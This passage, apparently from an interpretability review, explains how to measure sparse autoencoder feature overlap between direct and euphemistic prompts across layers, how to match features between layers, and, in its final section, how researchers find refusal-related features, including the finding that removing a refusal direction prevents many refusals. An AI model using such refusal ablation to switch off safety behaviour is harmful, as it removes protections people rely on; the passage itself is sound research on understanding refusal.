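The slope is the only one of the four that measures change, but a straight line poorly describes a curve that rises and then falls. It is better to divide the layers into early, middle and late groups before looking at the data, then compare the average excess in each group. Here the averages are 0.16 for layers 0 and 10, 0.33 for layers 20 to 40, and 0.09 for layers 50 and 60. The prompts converge up to the middle of the model and then diverge. Resampling the items gives a confidence interval for each difference between groups.

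Requiring the excess to stay above the margin at several consecutive layers also improves the first-layer summary. In the example, this changes the reported layer from 0, where shared words or punctuation could explain the overlap, to 20.

### Karne's curves for script, wording, language and meaning

Karne measured how much feature overlap remains when a sentence changes in script, wording or language, using 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. This is the closest evidence to a curve of feature overlap by layer for euphemisms.

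Serbian is useful for this purpose because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne could therefore change the script of a sentence without changing its words. Each sentence is paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and all three appear in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, for a total of 3,600 texts. Karne extracted the features active at the last token of each text, at all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B.

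| Texts compared | What differs | Mean Jaccard index | Change across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin script | Script | 0.73 | High until a sharp drop near the output |
| English original and paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | Roughly flat |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | High in early layers, then a decline through the second half |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | Early drop, rise to 0.57, then a decline |

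English originals and unrelated Russian sentences had a mean index of 0.13. These pairs differ in script, language and wording, as do those in the last row, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that some features depend on meaning. At the peak of 0.57, in the lower-middle layers, two sets of 22 features would share about 16.

Only the last row has a baseline of this kind. For the script comparison, Karne's baseline pairs a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic with an unrelated Russian one. The two Serbian versions share language, wording and meaning, while the baseline pair shares none of these, so the difference in overlap between the two pairs can't be attributed to meaning alone.

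The rise and fall of the last curve fits an earlier account of how multilingual models work. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) gave models non-English prompts with only one correct next word, and tracked the vector at the last token from layer to layer. In the middle layers, the researchers could already decode a word with the right meaning from the vector, but the English version was more probable than the one in the prompt's language. The vector moved to a region specific to the prompt's language only in the final layers. The paper describes these stages as an input space, a concept space and an output space.

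In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a model's MLPs compute instead of rebuilding a single vector. They found highly similar features across languages, followed by language-specific decoding.

On this account, English and Russian texts would be most alike in the middle layers and become less alike as the model prepares to continue in one language or the other. Karne considers this a plausible explanation for the late declines in the script and language curves but makes no strong claim, because the corresponding baselines are roughly flat in the later layers. If those layers mainly represented the output language, we might expect unrelated Serbian sentences to become more alike there, but they did not.

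### Replications and limits

The main pattern also appeared in Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B, though the curves for the 1B model were noisier. To compare models with different numbers of layers, Karne plotted the curves against relative depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English–Russian overlap again peaked in the middle of the network, and the overlap between English paraphrases stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The Gemma curves also kept their shape when Karne changed the SAEs' width or L0, so the rise in the middle layers is unlikely to come from one unusual set of SAEs.

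The evidence is also narrow because Serbian and Russian are closely related and all the texts are translations or rewordings of the same 300 informative sentences. They include no tests of euphemisms. The curves depend on using the last token, since mean pooling made them erratic.

Karne also points out that when a specific feature fails to fire, a more general one may fire in its place. The index counts this as a difference even if most of the meaning is preserved. If this happens more often at some layers than others, it would change the shape of the curve.

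### Why a rise for euphemisms would need explaining

The flat curve for English paraphrases is the most relevant one for euphemisms, which are also rewordings within one language. If overlap rose with depth for euphemisms but not for ordinary paraphrases of the same sentences, rewording alone would not explain the rise.

One possible explanation is that the model takes several layers to work out a non-literal meaning. "Sacked" may activate features for job loss almost immediately, while "let Anna go" might first activate features for releasing or departing. Its overlap with "fired" would then start low and rise as attention adds information about the company and Anna. If this hypothesis is right, the gap between the paraphrase curve and the euphemism curve should shrink with depth, and it should shrink more for unfamiliar euphemisms than for common ones such as "passed away".

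But the excess over the baseline can change with depth even when the raw overlap curve is flat. Karne did not publish a curve for unrelated English sentences, and their overlap may change with depth. Suppose paraphrases overlap by 0.63 at every layer, while unrelated English sentences overlap by 0.35 at layer 10 and 0.20 at layer 40. The excess then rises from 0.28 to 0.43, so the paraphrases converge relative to the baseline.

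Karne's data show some sign of such a change. The content features that English and Russian texts shared were active on unrelated English sentences only about a quarter as often at layer 53 as at layer 16. They also became more likely to stay active on English paraphrases. These are selected features, so the full active sets may not change in the same way, but a euphemism study should still measure both reference curves itself rather than assume they are flat.

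### Other causes of a rising curve

A curve can also rise for reasons that have little to do with how the model represents meaning.

SAEs for different layers can differ in L0, the number of features active at once. Suppose each text has 12 active features at layer 10 and 24 at layer 30. At layer 10, the direct and euphemistic texts share six features, which gives an index of 6/18 = 0.33, and unrelated texts share none. At layer 30, every text activates the same 12 extra features. The index for the pair rises to 18/30 = 0.60, but the index for unrelated texts rises from 0 to 12/36 = 0.33. The pair's excess over unrelated texts therefore falls from 0.33 to 0.27, even though its raw index nearly doubles.

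Having more features active can also reduce overlap if the added ones are weak and unstable, as Huang and colleagues found for rare features in TopK SAEs. Plotting average set size alongside overlap shows whether the two change together. A researcher can also repeat the comparison with a fixed number of features at every layer, such as the ten whose activations are proportionally furthest above their thresholds.

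**Changing SAE quality.** An SAE may capture a prompt's content well at one layer and badly at another, and the usual reconstruction score can hide this. The score can mislead because of massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the residual stream at certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines ten models and finds that, in their middle layers, massive activations cause 70–99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction gets a high score even if it misses much of the rest.

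If w is the share of variance along this direction, and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

error in the rest ≈ reported error / (1 − w)

The share w can change greatly with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the final layer. An SAE with a reported error of 2% would miss about 29% of the remaining variance at layer 12 (0.02/0.07) and about 2% at the final layer (0.02/0.89). If the overlap between two prompts rose from layer 12 to the final layer, the cause might be that the SAE reconstructs the remaining variance better there.

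This matters more for Gemma Scope 2, the public suite Karne used for the main results, than for Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. The error outside the dominant direction was typically about 2.1 times the reported error for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02–1.05 times for the other two suites. Karne's Llama curves are therefore less exposed to this problem.

The choice of token can also affect overlap. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 features active at tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. Two prompts compared at such a token could share most of their features regardless of meaning. The safest check is to measure reconstruction error on the study's own prompts, at the chosen token, with the dominant direction removed.

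Feature overlap between unrelated texts may also increase with depth. For example, near the output, the last token of almost any sentence may activate features that help the model predict a line break or the start of a new sentence. Raw overlap would then rise for every pair of texts. Subtracting the overlap between unrelated texts with the same ending removes most of this effect.

Two prompts that end in the same token, such as a full stop, share features in early layers because of that token. This overlap fades as the model adds information from the rest of each sentence, which can leave a low point. A researcher who measures a later increase from that point may overstate its size.

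### Checks on the raw activations

If a rise comes from the SAEs, it should be weaker or absent in the residual-stream vectors themselves. Three measures are common.

Cosine similarity is a simple way to compare the two vectors of one pair, but massive activations can distort it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier work in which a few dimensions dominated the cosine similarity between word representations. Suppose two vectors share one entry of 10, and the remaining parts of the vectors each have length 10 and are perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarity of the full vectors is 100/200 = 0.50. If the shared entry grows to 30 at a later layer, the similarity rises to 900/1,000 = 0.90, even though the remaining parts are still perpendicular. Subtracting each layer's average vector over many prompts, or removing the dominant direction, reduces this distortion.

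Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares two groups of vectors. Here, matrix X would contain the vectors of all the direct prompts at a layer, and matrix Y those of the euphemistic prompts, with the items in the same order. SVCCA first keeps only the directions in which each group varies most. It then finds weights a and b that make Xa and Yb as strongly correlated as possible, repeats this for further directions, and averages the correlations.

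With 300 items and 4,096 entries in each Llama-3.1-8B vector, keeping too many directions can produce perfect correlations even in random data. Keeping perhaps 20 directions and comparing the result with shuffled pairs guards against this.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances within each group. For the direct prompts, the researcher calculates

D_ij = ‖x_i − x_j‖

for every two items i and j, which gives 44,850 distances for 300 items. The same calculation for the euphemistic prompts gives a second list, and the RSA score is the rank correlation between the two. It is high if items that are close together in direct wording are also close together in euphemistic wording.

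These measures can disagree. If every euphemism added the same politeness vector to the direct prompt's vector, the distances within the group would stay the same and RSA would be 1. SVCCA would also be 1 because it ignores constant shifts, but cosine similarity could be much lower. High RSA with low cosine similarity would therefore suggest a common difference in tone rather than a failure to represent the same events.

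Shared names and objects can distort all three measures, just as they can raise feature overlap, so the control sentence in which the company praises Anna is needed here too.

### Two models instead of two prompts

Studies of convergence between models use SVCCA and RSA differently, and their results are easy to mistake for layer curves of prompts. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, using a method from Lan and colleagues. They ran the same text through both models and paired each SAE feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then applied SVCCA and RSA to two matrices whose rows were the decoder directions of the paired features rather than prompts.

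The middle layers were the most similar. SVCCA reached 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, both about halfway through, compared with around 0.35 for early layers. Randomly paired features averaged between 0.005 and 0.034. RSA showed the same pattern with much lower values, up to 0.22 in the middle layers and below 0.08 in the early and late layers.

A third measure, the average correlation between the activations of paired features, gave different results. It was among the highest for two early pairs of layers (layer 2 with layer 2, and layer 6 with layer 6) and one late pair (layer 22 of the smaller model with layer 39 of the larger). Two early features can fire on the same tokens, such as commas, even though their decoder directions relate differently to the other features. Which layers are most similar therefore depends on whether the researcher compares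 when features fire or how their directions are arranged.

The peak in the middle layers resembles Karne's, and both may occur because general concepts are most prominent there. But the study provides little evidence about whether two prompts converge. Both models could have nearly the same feature for "fired" and nearly the same feature for "let go", even if those two features remain separate within each model.

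### Why similar features don't mean similar processing

Even a rise in overlap that passes all these checks shows only that two prompts activate increasingly similar features at the chosen token. The model may still process the prompts differently, because a feature's effect depends on how later layers use it.

A linear classifier that reads SAE features makes the point easy to see. Its score is the sum of each activation a_i multiplied by a weight w_i, plus a constant. If a second prompt changes the activations to a_i′, the score changes by

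Σ w_i (a_i′ − a_i)

Suppose two prompts each have 22 active features and share 21 of them at equal strength. Their Jaccard index is 21/23, or 0.91. If the one feature missing from the second prompt has a large weight, the classifier could still reach the opposite decision. Two prompts could also have few features in common and get nearly the same classifier score if the differing features have weights near zero.

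Mei and Ma trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding irrelevant context or changing a prompt's format or wording changed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions. Mei and Ma then took a small part of the active set, about 20 features that repeatedly changed in the same direction, and reset them to their values on the original prompt. This reversed about 72% of the errors in both models. An overlap score would weight these features the same as any others. However, the classifiers were separate from the language models, so the experiment doesn't show that the models' own behaviour depends on the same features.

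Two prompts with identical features at the full stop could still lead to different answers, because later layers can use attention to read information directly from other tokens, such as "fired" or "go". The SAE's reconstruction error may also contain a difference between the prompts that later layers use.

Finding the layer at which information starts to affect the output requires an intervention. In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces a vector in the model's run on one prompt with the corresponding vector from another prompt and observes how the output changes. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues did this with word translation prompts in Llama-2. If inserting a vector changes the language of the answer but not the concept, the vector already encodes the output language but not yet the concept to be translated. They found that the output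 language was encoded at an earlier layer than the concept. An overlap curve for the same prompts would combine language and concept features in one score, so it couldn't have revealed this order.

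## Comparing features from different layers

A layer curve shows how much two prompts' active features overlap at each layer, but not whether the shared features stay the same from one layer to the next. Comparing feature numbers between layers can't show this either. Each layer's dictionary is trained separately, so it is meaningless that a feature at layer 10 and a feature at layer 11 are both numbered 512.

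### Why matching numbers mean nothing

The toy SAE from earlier, with five features and all thresholds at 0.5, shows the problem. Suppose the layer 11 dictionary contains the same features as the layer 10 dictionary, but in a different order.

| Feature number | Direction at layer 10 | Direction at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
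| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

If the residual stream at some token is (2, 1) at both layers, the active set is {1, 2} at layer 10 and {3, 4} at layer 11. The Jaccard index of the two sets is then 0, its minimum, even though the vector has not changed. If the model instead reverses the vector to (−2, −1) at layer 11, the active set there is {1, 2} and the index is 1, its maximum.

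With real dictionaries, the index would nearly always be close to 0, the level expected by chance. A researcher who plotted this overlap might conclude that the model replaces all its features at every layer.

A layer curve avoids this error because it compares the two prompts only within each layer. It can support a claim such as "the prompts overlap more at layer 11 than at layer 10". But claiming that a job-loss feature shared at layer 10 persists at layer 11 requires evidence that links a feature in one layer's dictionary to a feature in the other's. That evidence can come from the SAEs' weights, from the features' activity on a large body of text, or from dictionaries trained to connect several layers.

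### Matching by weights

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced SAE Match, which needs only the weights of two SAEs and no text. It gives every feature in one dictionary exactly one partner in the other. If d_i is the direction of feature i at the earlier layer and e_j that of feature j at the later one, the method looks for the pairing π that minimises

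Σ ‖d_i − e_π(i)‖²

The total squared length of all the directions is the same for any pairing, so this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the products d_i · e_π(i). There are too many pairings to try them all, but this is the linear assignment problem, for which efficient algorithms exist. Balagansky and colleagues matched encoder weights along with the decoder directions. Using the decoder alone worked about as well, while using the encoder alone worked poorly.

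They also fold the JumpReLU thresholds into the weights before matching. Residual-stream vectors in Gemma 2 grow longer with depth, while the decoder directions keep similar lengths, so the growth appears in the activations and thresholds. For a feature with threshold θ, folding divides the encoder row and bias by θ, multiplies the decoder direction by θ, and sets the threshold to 1. For example, a feature with a threshold of 2, an activation of 6 and a direction of length 1 adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction. After folding, its activation is 3 and its direction has length 2, so it still adds the same vector.

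Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the matching account for the size of each feature's contribution. It also gives features with high thresholds more influence on the pairing, because the product of two folded directions is the original product multiplied by both thresholds.

To test the matches, Balagansky and colleagues applied the method to Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and asked GPT-4o mini whether the labels of paired features had the same meaning. Folding improved the results. But in the first layers, almost no pairs had labels with the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Paired features were also less likely to be active together in the early layers, but the probability did not fall to zero, so some of the early matches may be better than their labels suggest.

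Balagansky and colleagues explain the rise in match quality with depth mainly by differences in L0, the number of features active at once. Their SAEs had an average L0 of 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, compared with 69 to 83 from layer 7 to layer 24. If 141 features are active at one layer and 59 at the next, a one-to-one pairing leaves at least 82 active features with inactive partners, however good the matches are. When they chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, the matched features approximated the next layer's vectors much better. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, the approximation was best at an L0 of about 70, and matching all the active features became harder when there were more than 100. A rise in match quality with depth can therefore come partly from the choice of SAEs.

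The requirement that every feature has exactly one partner causes trouble when features split or merge. Suppose the earlier layer has features for "fired" and "let go", and the later layer has features for job loss and permission. The invented products of their directions are:

| | Job loss | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| "Fired" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "Let go" | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The earlier layer's "fired" and "let go" features are both closest to the later layer's job-loss feature, so they may have merged. But one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with job loss. Pairing "fired" with job loss and "let go" with permission gives a total similarity of 1.5, while the reverse gives 1.0, so the method selects the first option. The "let go" feature would then appear to have turned into a feature for permission. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one to one.

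### Errors over several layers

A researcher can match SAE features in layer 10 directly with those in layer 20, or match each layer's features with the next layer's and follow the chain. The chain shows the intermediate steps, but one wrong link leads to an unrelated feature, and the rest of the chain follows that feature instead. If each link were correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of chains would be correct after five links and 35% after ten.

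Balagansky and colleagues tried both methods starting from layers 10, 12 and 20. Chains gave adequate results for nearby layers but diverged from the direct matches when the layers were farther apart. The language model's ratings of similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. This supports following a feature over a few layers, but not across a whole 62-layer model.

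They also tested whether matched features could replace a layer. They encoded the vector before the layer with the earlier SAE, renumbered the features according to the matching, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 on, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But using the earlier SAE's own reconstruction, with no matching, did about as well, so the result is not strong evidence for the matches. The test is fairly easy to pass because the residual stream changes so little between adjacent layers.

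### What decoder similarity can miss

A simpler method links each feature to every feature in the next layer whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. This lets features split and merge, but it assumes that a feature develops from one that points in a similar direction.

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained separate SAEs on the residual stream after each layer and on layer 8's MLP output. They then looked for cases where a residual-stream feature from layer 7 and a feature of the MLP output together predicted a residual-stream feature at layer 8. To check for a causal link, they removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured how much the layer 8 feature changed.

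The effect was strong (at least two standard deviations of the target feature) in 38,125 of 262,735 combinations. In 88.0% of the strong cases, neither the layer 7 feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the target. Even with a cutoff of 0.4, this was true of 62.1%. In Gemma-3-4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations between layers 21 and 22, and both similarities were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong cases.

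A case counted as strong only if removing the MLP feature changed the target considerably, so these percentages leave out features that pass through the layer without the MLP's help. They therefore don't mean that cosine matching misses most persisting features. When the MLP feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target, 70.2% of combinations showed a strong effect. A high cosine is therefore decent evidence of a link, though a low one is only weak evidence against it.

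A euphemism might produce the kind of case that cosine matching misses. A layer 7 feature for releasing something, combined with an MLP feature for employment, could activate a job-loss feature at layer 8 that points in a different direction from either. Cosine matching would list the job-loss feature as new.

### Matching by activity

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared when features fire instead of where they point. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small, recorded the activations of 24,576 features at each of 12 layers, and calculated four measures for every pair of features in adjacent layers. One was the Pearson correlation of their activations. The others use only whether each feature is active, which here means at 20% or more of its maximum:

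- **Jaccard similarity:** how often both are active, as a share of the tokens where at least one is.
- **Sufficiency:** how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.
- **Necessity:** how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.

Suppose a feature for letting go of anything is active on 1,000 tokens, a job-loss feature at the next layer is active on 200, and both are active on 180. The Jaccard similarity is 180/1,020 = 0.18 and sufficiency is 180/1,000 = 0.18, but necessity is 180/200 = 0.90. Nearly all of the job-loss feature's tokens also activate the general feature, but they make up only a small part of its range. We would expect this if the later feature were a specialised version of the earlier one, and a one-to-one match could easily miss that relationship.

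Balcells and colleagues found several such patterns. Some features passed through many layers almost unchanged. For example, a feature for panic had a correlation of at least 0.96 with its successor at each step from layer 0 to layer 6. Others seemed to combine features from the previous layer. A layer 2 feature for lamb was active almost only when two layer 1 features were both active, one for sheep and one for the word "Lamb", which resembles a logical AND. A layer 2 feature for the word "currently" was nearly always active when either of two layer 1 features was, one for current status and one for ongoing events, which resembles an OR. Other features were more specialised than the ones they followed, such as a feature for evidence in court that followed one for evidence in law, economics and science.

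More than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the next layer with a correlation of at least 0.95, and this share rose to 80% in later layers. If the next SAE had simply failed to learn a feature, some of that feature should remain in the SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues found no evidence of this for the features they checked, and they suggest that these features had split or merged.

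The rise towards 80% seems to contradict SAE Match, whose results improved in later layers, but the two studies used different models, SAEs and standards for matching features. A specialised feature might have a label similar to its predecessor's and still have a correlation with it far below 0.95. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether features generally become more or less persistent with depth.

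Activity matching needs a lot of text because most features are rarely active. Between layers 4 and 5, 96% of feature pairs were active together on ten or fewer tokens out of 2 million, and 86% still were with 10 million tokens. A correlation based on so few shared activations can arise by chance.

Two features often being active together also doesn't prove that one causes the other. Balcells and colleagues set earlier features to zero and found that correlation was only weakly related to the effect on later features. They counted only activations above 20% of a feature's maximum, so a match may not hold for the weak activations included in a prompt's set of active features.

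### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers. It takes the residual-stream vectors of one token from all these layers, passes each through that layer's own encoder, and adds the results to get a single list of active features:

f = σ(Σ W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ + b)

The sum is over the layers ℓ. Each layer has its own decoder, which reconstructs that layer's vector from the shared list of feature activations. Feature 512 therefore has the same activation at every layer but a separate decoder vector for each one, whose length shows how much the feature contributes there. A feature with long decoder vectors at layers 20 to 24 and short ones elsewhere contributes mainly in the middle of the model.

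This is useful for studying how a feature's direction changes with depth, but limited for comparing prompts, because the lengths are fixed after training. A feature therefore has the same profile across layers for every prompt on which it is active. Suppose the model represents job loss at layer 5 for "fired" but only at layer 20 for "let go". If the same crosscoder feature is active on both, it will appear to contribute in the same proportions at each layer, so the comparison won't show the delay.

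Crosscoders also need about L times as many parameters as one ordinary SAE to cover L layers, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. They add that adjusting a feature at one particular layer is hard because the encoder has already combined all the layers.

### RouteSAE

Shi and colleagues propose an alternative, RouteSAE, which uses a single SAE for all the layers it covers. A small component called a router adds up the residual-stream vectors from these layers and calculates a probability for each layer. It then multiplies the vector from the most probable layer by that layer's probability and sends the result to the shared SAE. The output is one list of active features and the layer they came from.

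RouteSAE, using layers from the middle half of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, found 22.5% more interpretable features at an L0 of 64 than ordinary SAEs that read only layer 11, and its features scored 22.3% higher for interpretability. Choosing layers at random also produced higher scores than ordinary SAEs, and sometimes more features than the trained router. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using several layers rather than choosing the right one.

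RouteSAE reads only one layer at a time, which makes it difficult to follow a feature through depth. It might take the direct prompt's features from layer 6 and the euphemism's from layer 10. The feature numbers would refer to the same dictionary, so intersecting the lists would make sense, but a difference between them could come from the prompts or from the layers. A researcher could try to encode every layer's vector with the shared SAE, but it was trained only on vectors that the router had selected and rescaled, so its features might be unreliable on others. Shi and colleagues say that the method is not yet optimised for finding cross-layer features.

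### Training each layer to predict the next

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train the dictionaries to correspond. Their method, S2S, first trains an encoder and decoder at each layer to predict the next layer's residual-stream vector. A second phase then works backwards from the output:

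1. Encode the vector entering layer t as a short list of active features.
2. Decode the list into a prediction of the vector after that layer.
3. Encode the prediction with the next layer's encoder, which training has already fixed.
4. Adjust layer t's encoder and decoder so that the resulting activations match those from the real vector.

The trained weights give the strength of the link between each feature and every feature at the next layer, so a feature can have several successors. In GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest links held an average of 54.5% of its total link strength with S2S, compared with 37.4% with crosscoders and 23.1% with ordinary SAEs. S2S had the most concentrated links of the compared methods in all eight models.

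Kaneko and colleagues note that such measures partly overlap with what the method is trained to do, and two controls show why this matters. The first uses the current vector, instead of a learned prediction, as the forecast of the next. Averaged over the eight models, it explained 32.3% of the variance in the next layer's feature scores, compared with 58.7% for S2S. More than half of the S2S result is therefore possible just because the residual stream changes slowly. The second control learns a direct map between the two lists, without going through a predicted residual-stream vector. Its features no longer had to describe the residual stream, yet its links were even more concentrated (76.6%) than those of S2S, so concentrated links alone are not evidence of a good match.

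The chains that Kaneko and colleagues followed in GPT-2 Large look plausible. A feature for positive evaluations kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it, while a feature for local grammar gradually lost its successor. These examples come from 20 chains, and language models did only a preliminary check of their meanings. The main independent evidence for S2S comes from changing features and measuring the effect on the model's output. This shows that the features affect the output, but not that a chain keeps the same meaning.

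Using S2S to compare euphemisms would have another drawback. Its training favours features with predictable successors, so it may exaggerate how long features persist.

### Very large activations

Massive activations can make important features seem to have no counterpart in another dictionary. These activations place most of the variance along one direction, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that TopK SAEs with different seeds reconstruct this direction from different features.

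For example, suppose the first of three entries is the dominant direction, and two SAEs reconstruct the vector (1.2, 0, 0). One adds (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), whose second entries cancel. The other adds (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), whose third entries cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, but each feature in one SAE has a cosine of only 0.36 with each feature in the other, so all four look unmatched.

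Removing one of these features also does a lot of damage, because the other's second or third entry is no longer cancelled, so such features come out near the top when researchers rank features by their effect on the model. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained with another seed. Of 50 features chosen at random, about 27 would have had no match in the models most affected. A researcher who follows only the most important features could easily conclude that the model discards them at every layer.

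Crosscoders have the same problem. When they were trained on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, only 2.7% of the 50 highest-ranked features recurred with another seed. Removing the dominant direction from both layers' vectors before training raised this to 93.0%. Across the whole dictionary, the share hardly changed (72.7% without the removal and 71.8% with it), so the distortion is concentrated among the features researchers are most likely to select.

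Removing the dominant direction requires training new SAEs, so with a public suite it is easier to exclude every feature whose squared cosine with that direction is at least 0.01. In the study's own SAEs, this removed between 0.72% and 3.92% of the features in use, and between 77.5% and 96% of the 50 most important remaining features recurred across seeds. These tests compared seeds rather than layers, but SAEs for different layers are also trained separately, so the same precaution makes sense. The dominant direction has to be calculated for each layer.

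### Following shared features through depth

None of these methods is reliable enough by itself to show that a feature persists, but a researcher can combine them to follow the features that a direct and a euphemistic prompt share:

1. **Find the shared features within each layer.** Intersect the two active sets at the same token position, and store the features active on only one prompt as well. Mark any that are also active on unrelated partners.
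2. **Match the dictionaries on other text.** Use SAEs with similar L0 values and several million tokens that don't include the test prompts. Calculate correlation, necessity, sufficiency and decoder similarity for adjacent layers, and set the cutoffs before looking at the prompts.
3. **Allow any number of successors.** A feature may have none, one or several. Flag features close to the dominant direction instead of treating them as lost.
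4. **Check the successors on the two prompts.** A good match between dictionaries doesn't guarantee that the successor is active on either prompt.
5. **Test longer chains directly.** After about five layers, compare the first and last features of the chain on the same text. If they rarely fire together, describe the chain as a series of related features rather than one persistent feature.
6. **Measure how many matches to expect.** Match two SAEs with different seeds at the same layer, where the model has changed nothing. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of such SAEs for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features matched. If 30% also match between layers by the same standard, the missing 70% is little evidence that the model has changed its features.

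The results should include the features without a match, as in this invented example.

| What happens to the shared features | Layer 10 to 11 | Layer 20 to 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor active on both prompts | 6 | 10 |
| Successor active on the direct prompt only | 2 | 1 |
| Successor active on the euphemism only | 1 | 0 |
| Successor active on neither prompt | 1 | 1 |
| No match found | 5 | 2 |
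| Total | 15 | 14 |

From layer 10 to layer 11, six of 15 shared features (40%) have a successor that both prompts share. Leaving out the five unmatched features would raise this to six of ten (60%). From layer 20 to layer 21, leaving out unmatched features would raise the figure only from 71% to 83%, so the two steps would look more alike than they are. When a feature has several successors, the researcher also needs a rule for choosing its row, such as using the successor with the highest correlation.

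The procedure should also run in the other direction, from features that are newly shared at a layer to their closest matches at the previous layer. Suppose a job-loss feature is active on both prompts at layer 21, but its closest match at layer 20 is active only on the direct prompt. This could mean that the model represents job loss later for "let go" than for "fired". But if the layer 20 feature narrowly missed its threshold on the euphemism, the delay may only be an effect of where the threshold was set. The evidence for a real delay is stronger if the matched features score far below their thresholds on the euphemism for several layers and then clearly above them, and if the same happens with other euphemisms.

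## Harm and refusal features in direct and reworded requests

Most active features have little to do with whether a model refuses a request, so the feature sets of two prompts can have a high Jaccard index even when the model replies to them differently. Studies of refusal therefore select the features that seem relevant and examine them separately.

### Ways to select the features

The simplest method compares how often each feature fires on two groups of prompts. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. For feature j, the score is

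Δ_j = f_j(refused) − f_j(answered)

where f_j is the share of prompts in a group on which the feature is active. They read the features just before the model's reply. A feature active on 90% of refused prompts and 30% of answered ones scores 0.60.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks features by difference in means, which is a feature's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. This can give a different result from comparing firing rates. If a feature fires on every prompt, at a strength of 6 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, its firing-rate score is 0 but its difference in means is 4.

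A third method starts from a refusal direction, which is the average residual-stream vector on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing this direction prevents many refusals and that adding it causes refusals. Researchers can select the SAE features whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

Attribution instead estimates each feature's effect on the output. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, define a score m as the probability that the reply starts with the first word of a compliant answer, minus the probability that it starts with "I", as in "I cannot help". The estimated effect of a feature is roughly

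(activation without refusal − original activation) × (change in m per unit of activation)

The first activation comes from a run with the refusal direction removed. If a feature's activation falls from 4 to 0 in that run, and each unit of activation lowers m by 0.05, its estimated effect is (0 − 4) × (−0.05) = 0.20. A feature for explosives might fire at 10 on the same prompt but have an effect of zero.

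Each method had problems when Yeo and colleagues tried it alone on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma, attribution ranked features for creativity and programming syntax near the top, probably because the score m depends only on the first word of the reply. Selecting by difference in activation also often picked irrelevant features. Selecting by cosine similarity across all layers worked for Llama but failed for Gemma, where it seemed to pick mostly features near the layer the refusal direction came from.

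Yeo and colleagues therefore combined two methods. They took the 10 features at each layer closest to the refusal direction and kept the 20 with the largest attributed effects overall. This approach depends on a good refusal direction, and they acknowledge that such a small set may leave out relevant features.

### Topic, harm or refusal

When a model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, the two sets of prompts differ in topic as well as in response. Yeo and colleagues illustrate attribution with requests for the steps to build a bomb and to build a cake. A feature for explosives would distinguish these prompts, but it might also fire on a question about bomb disposal that the model would answer.

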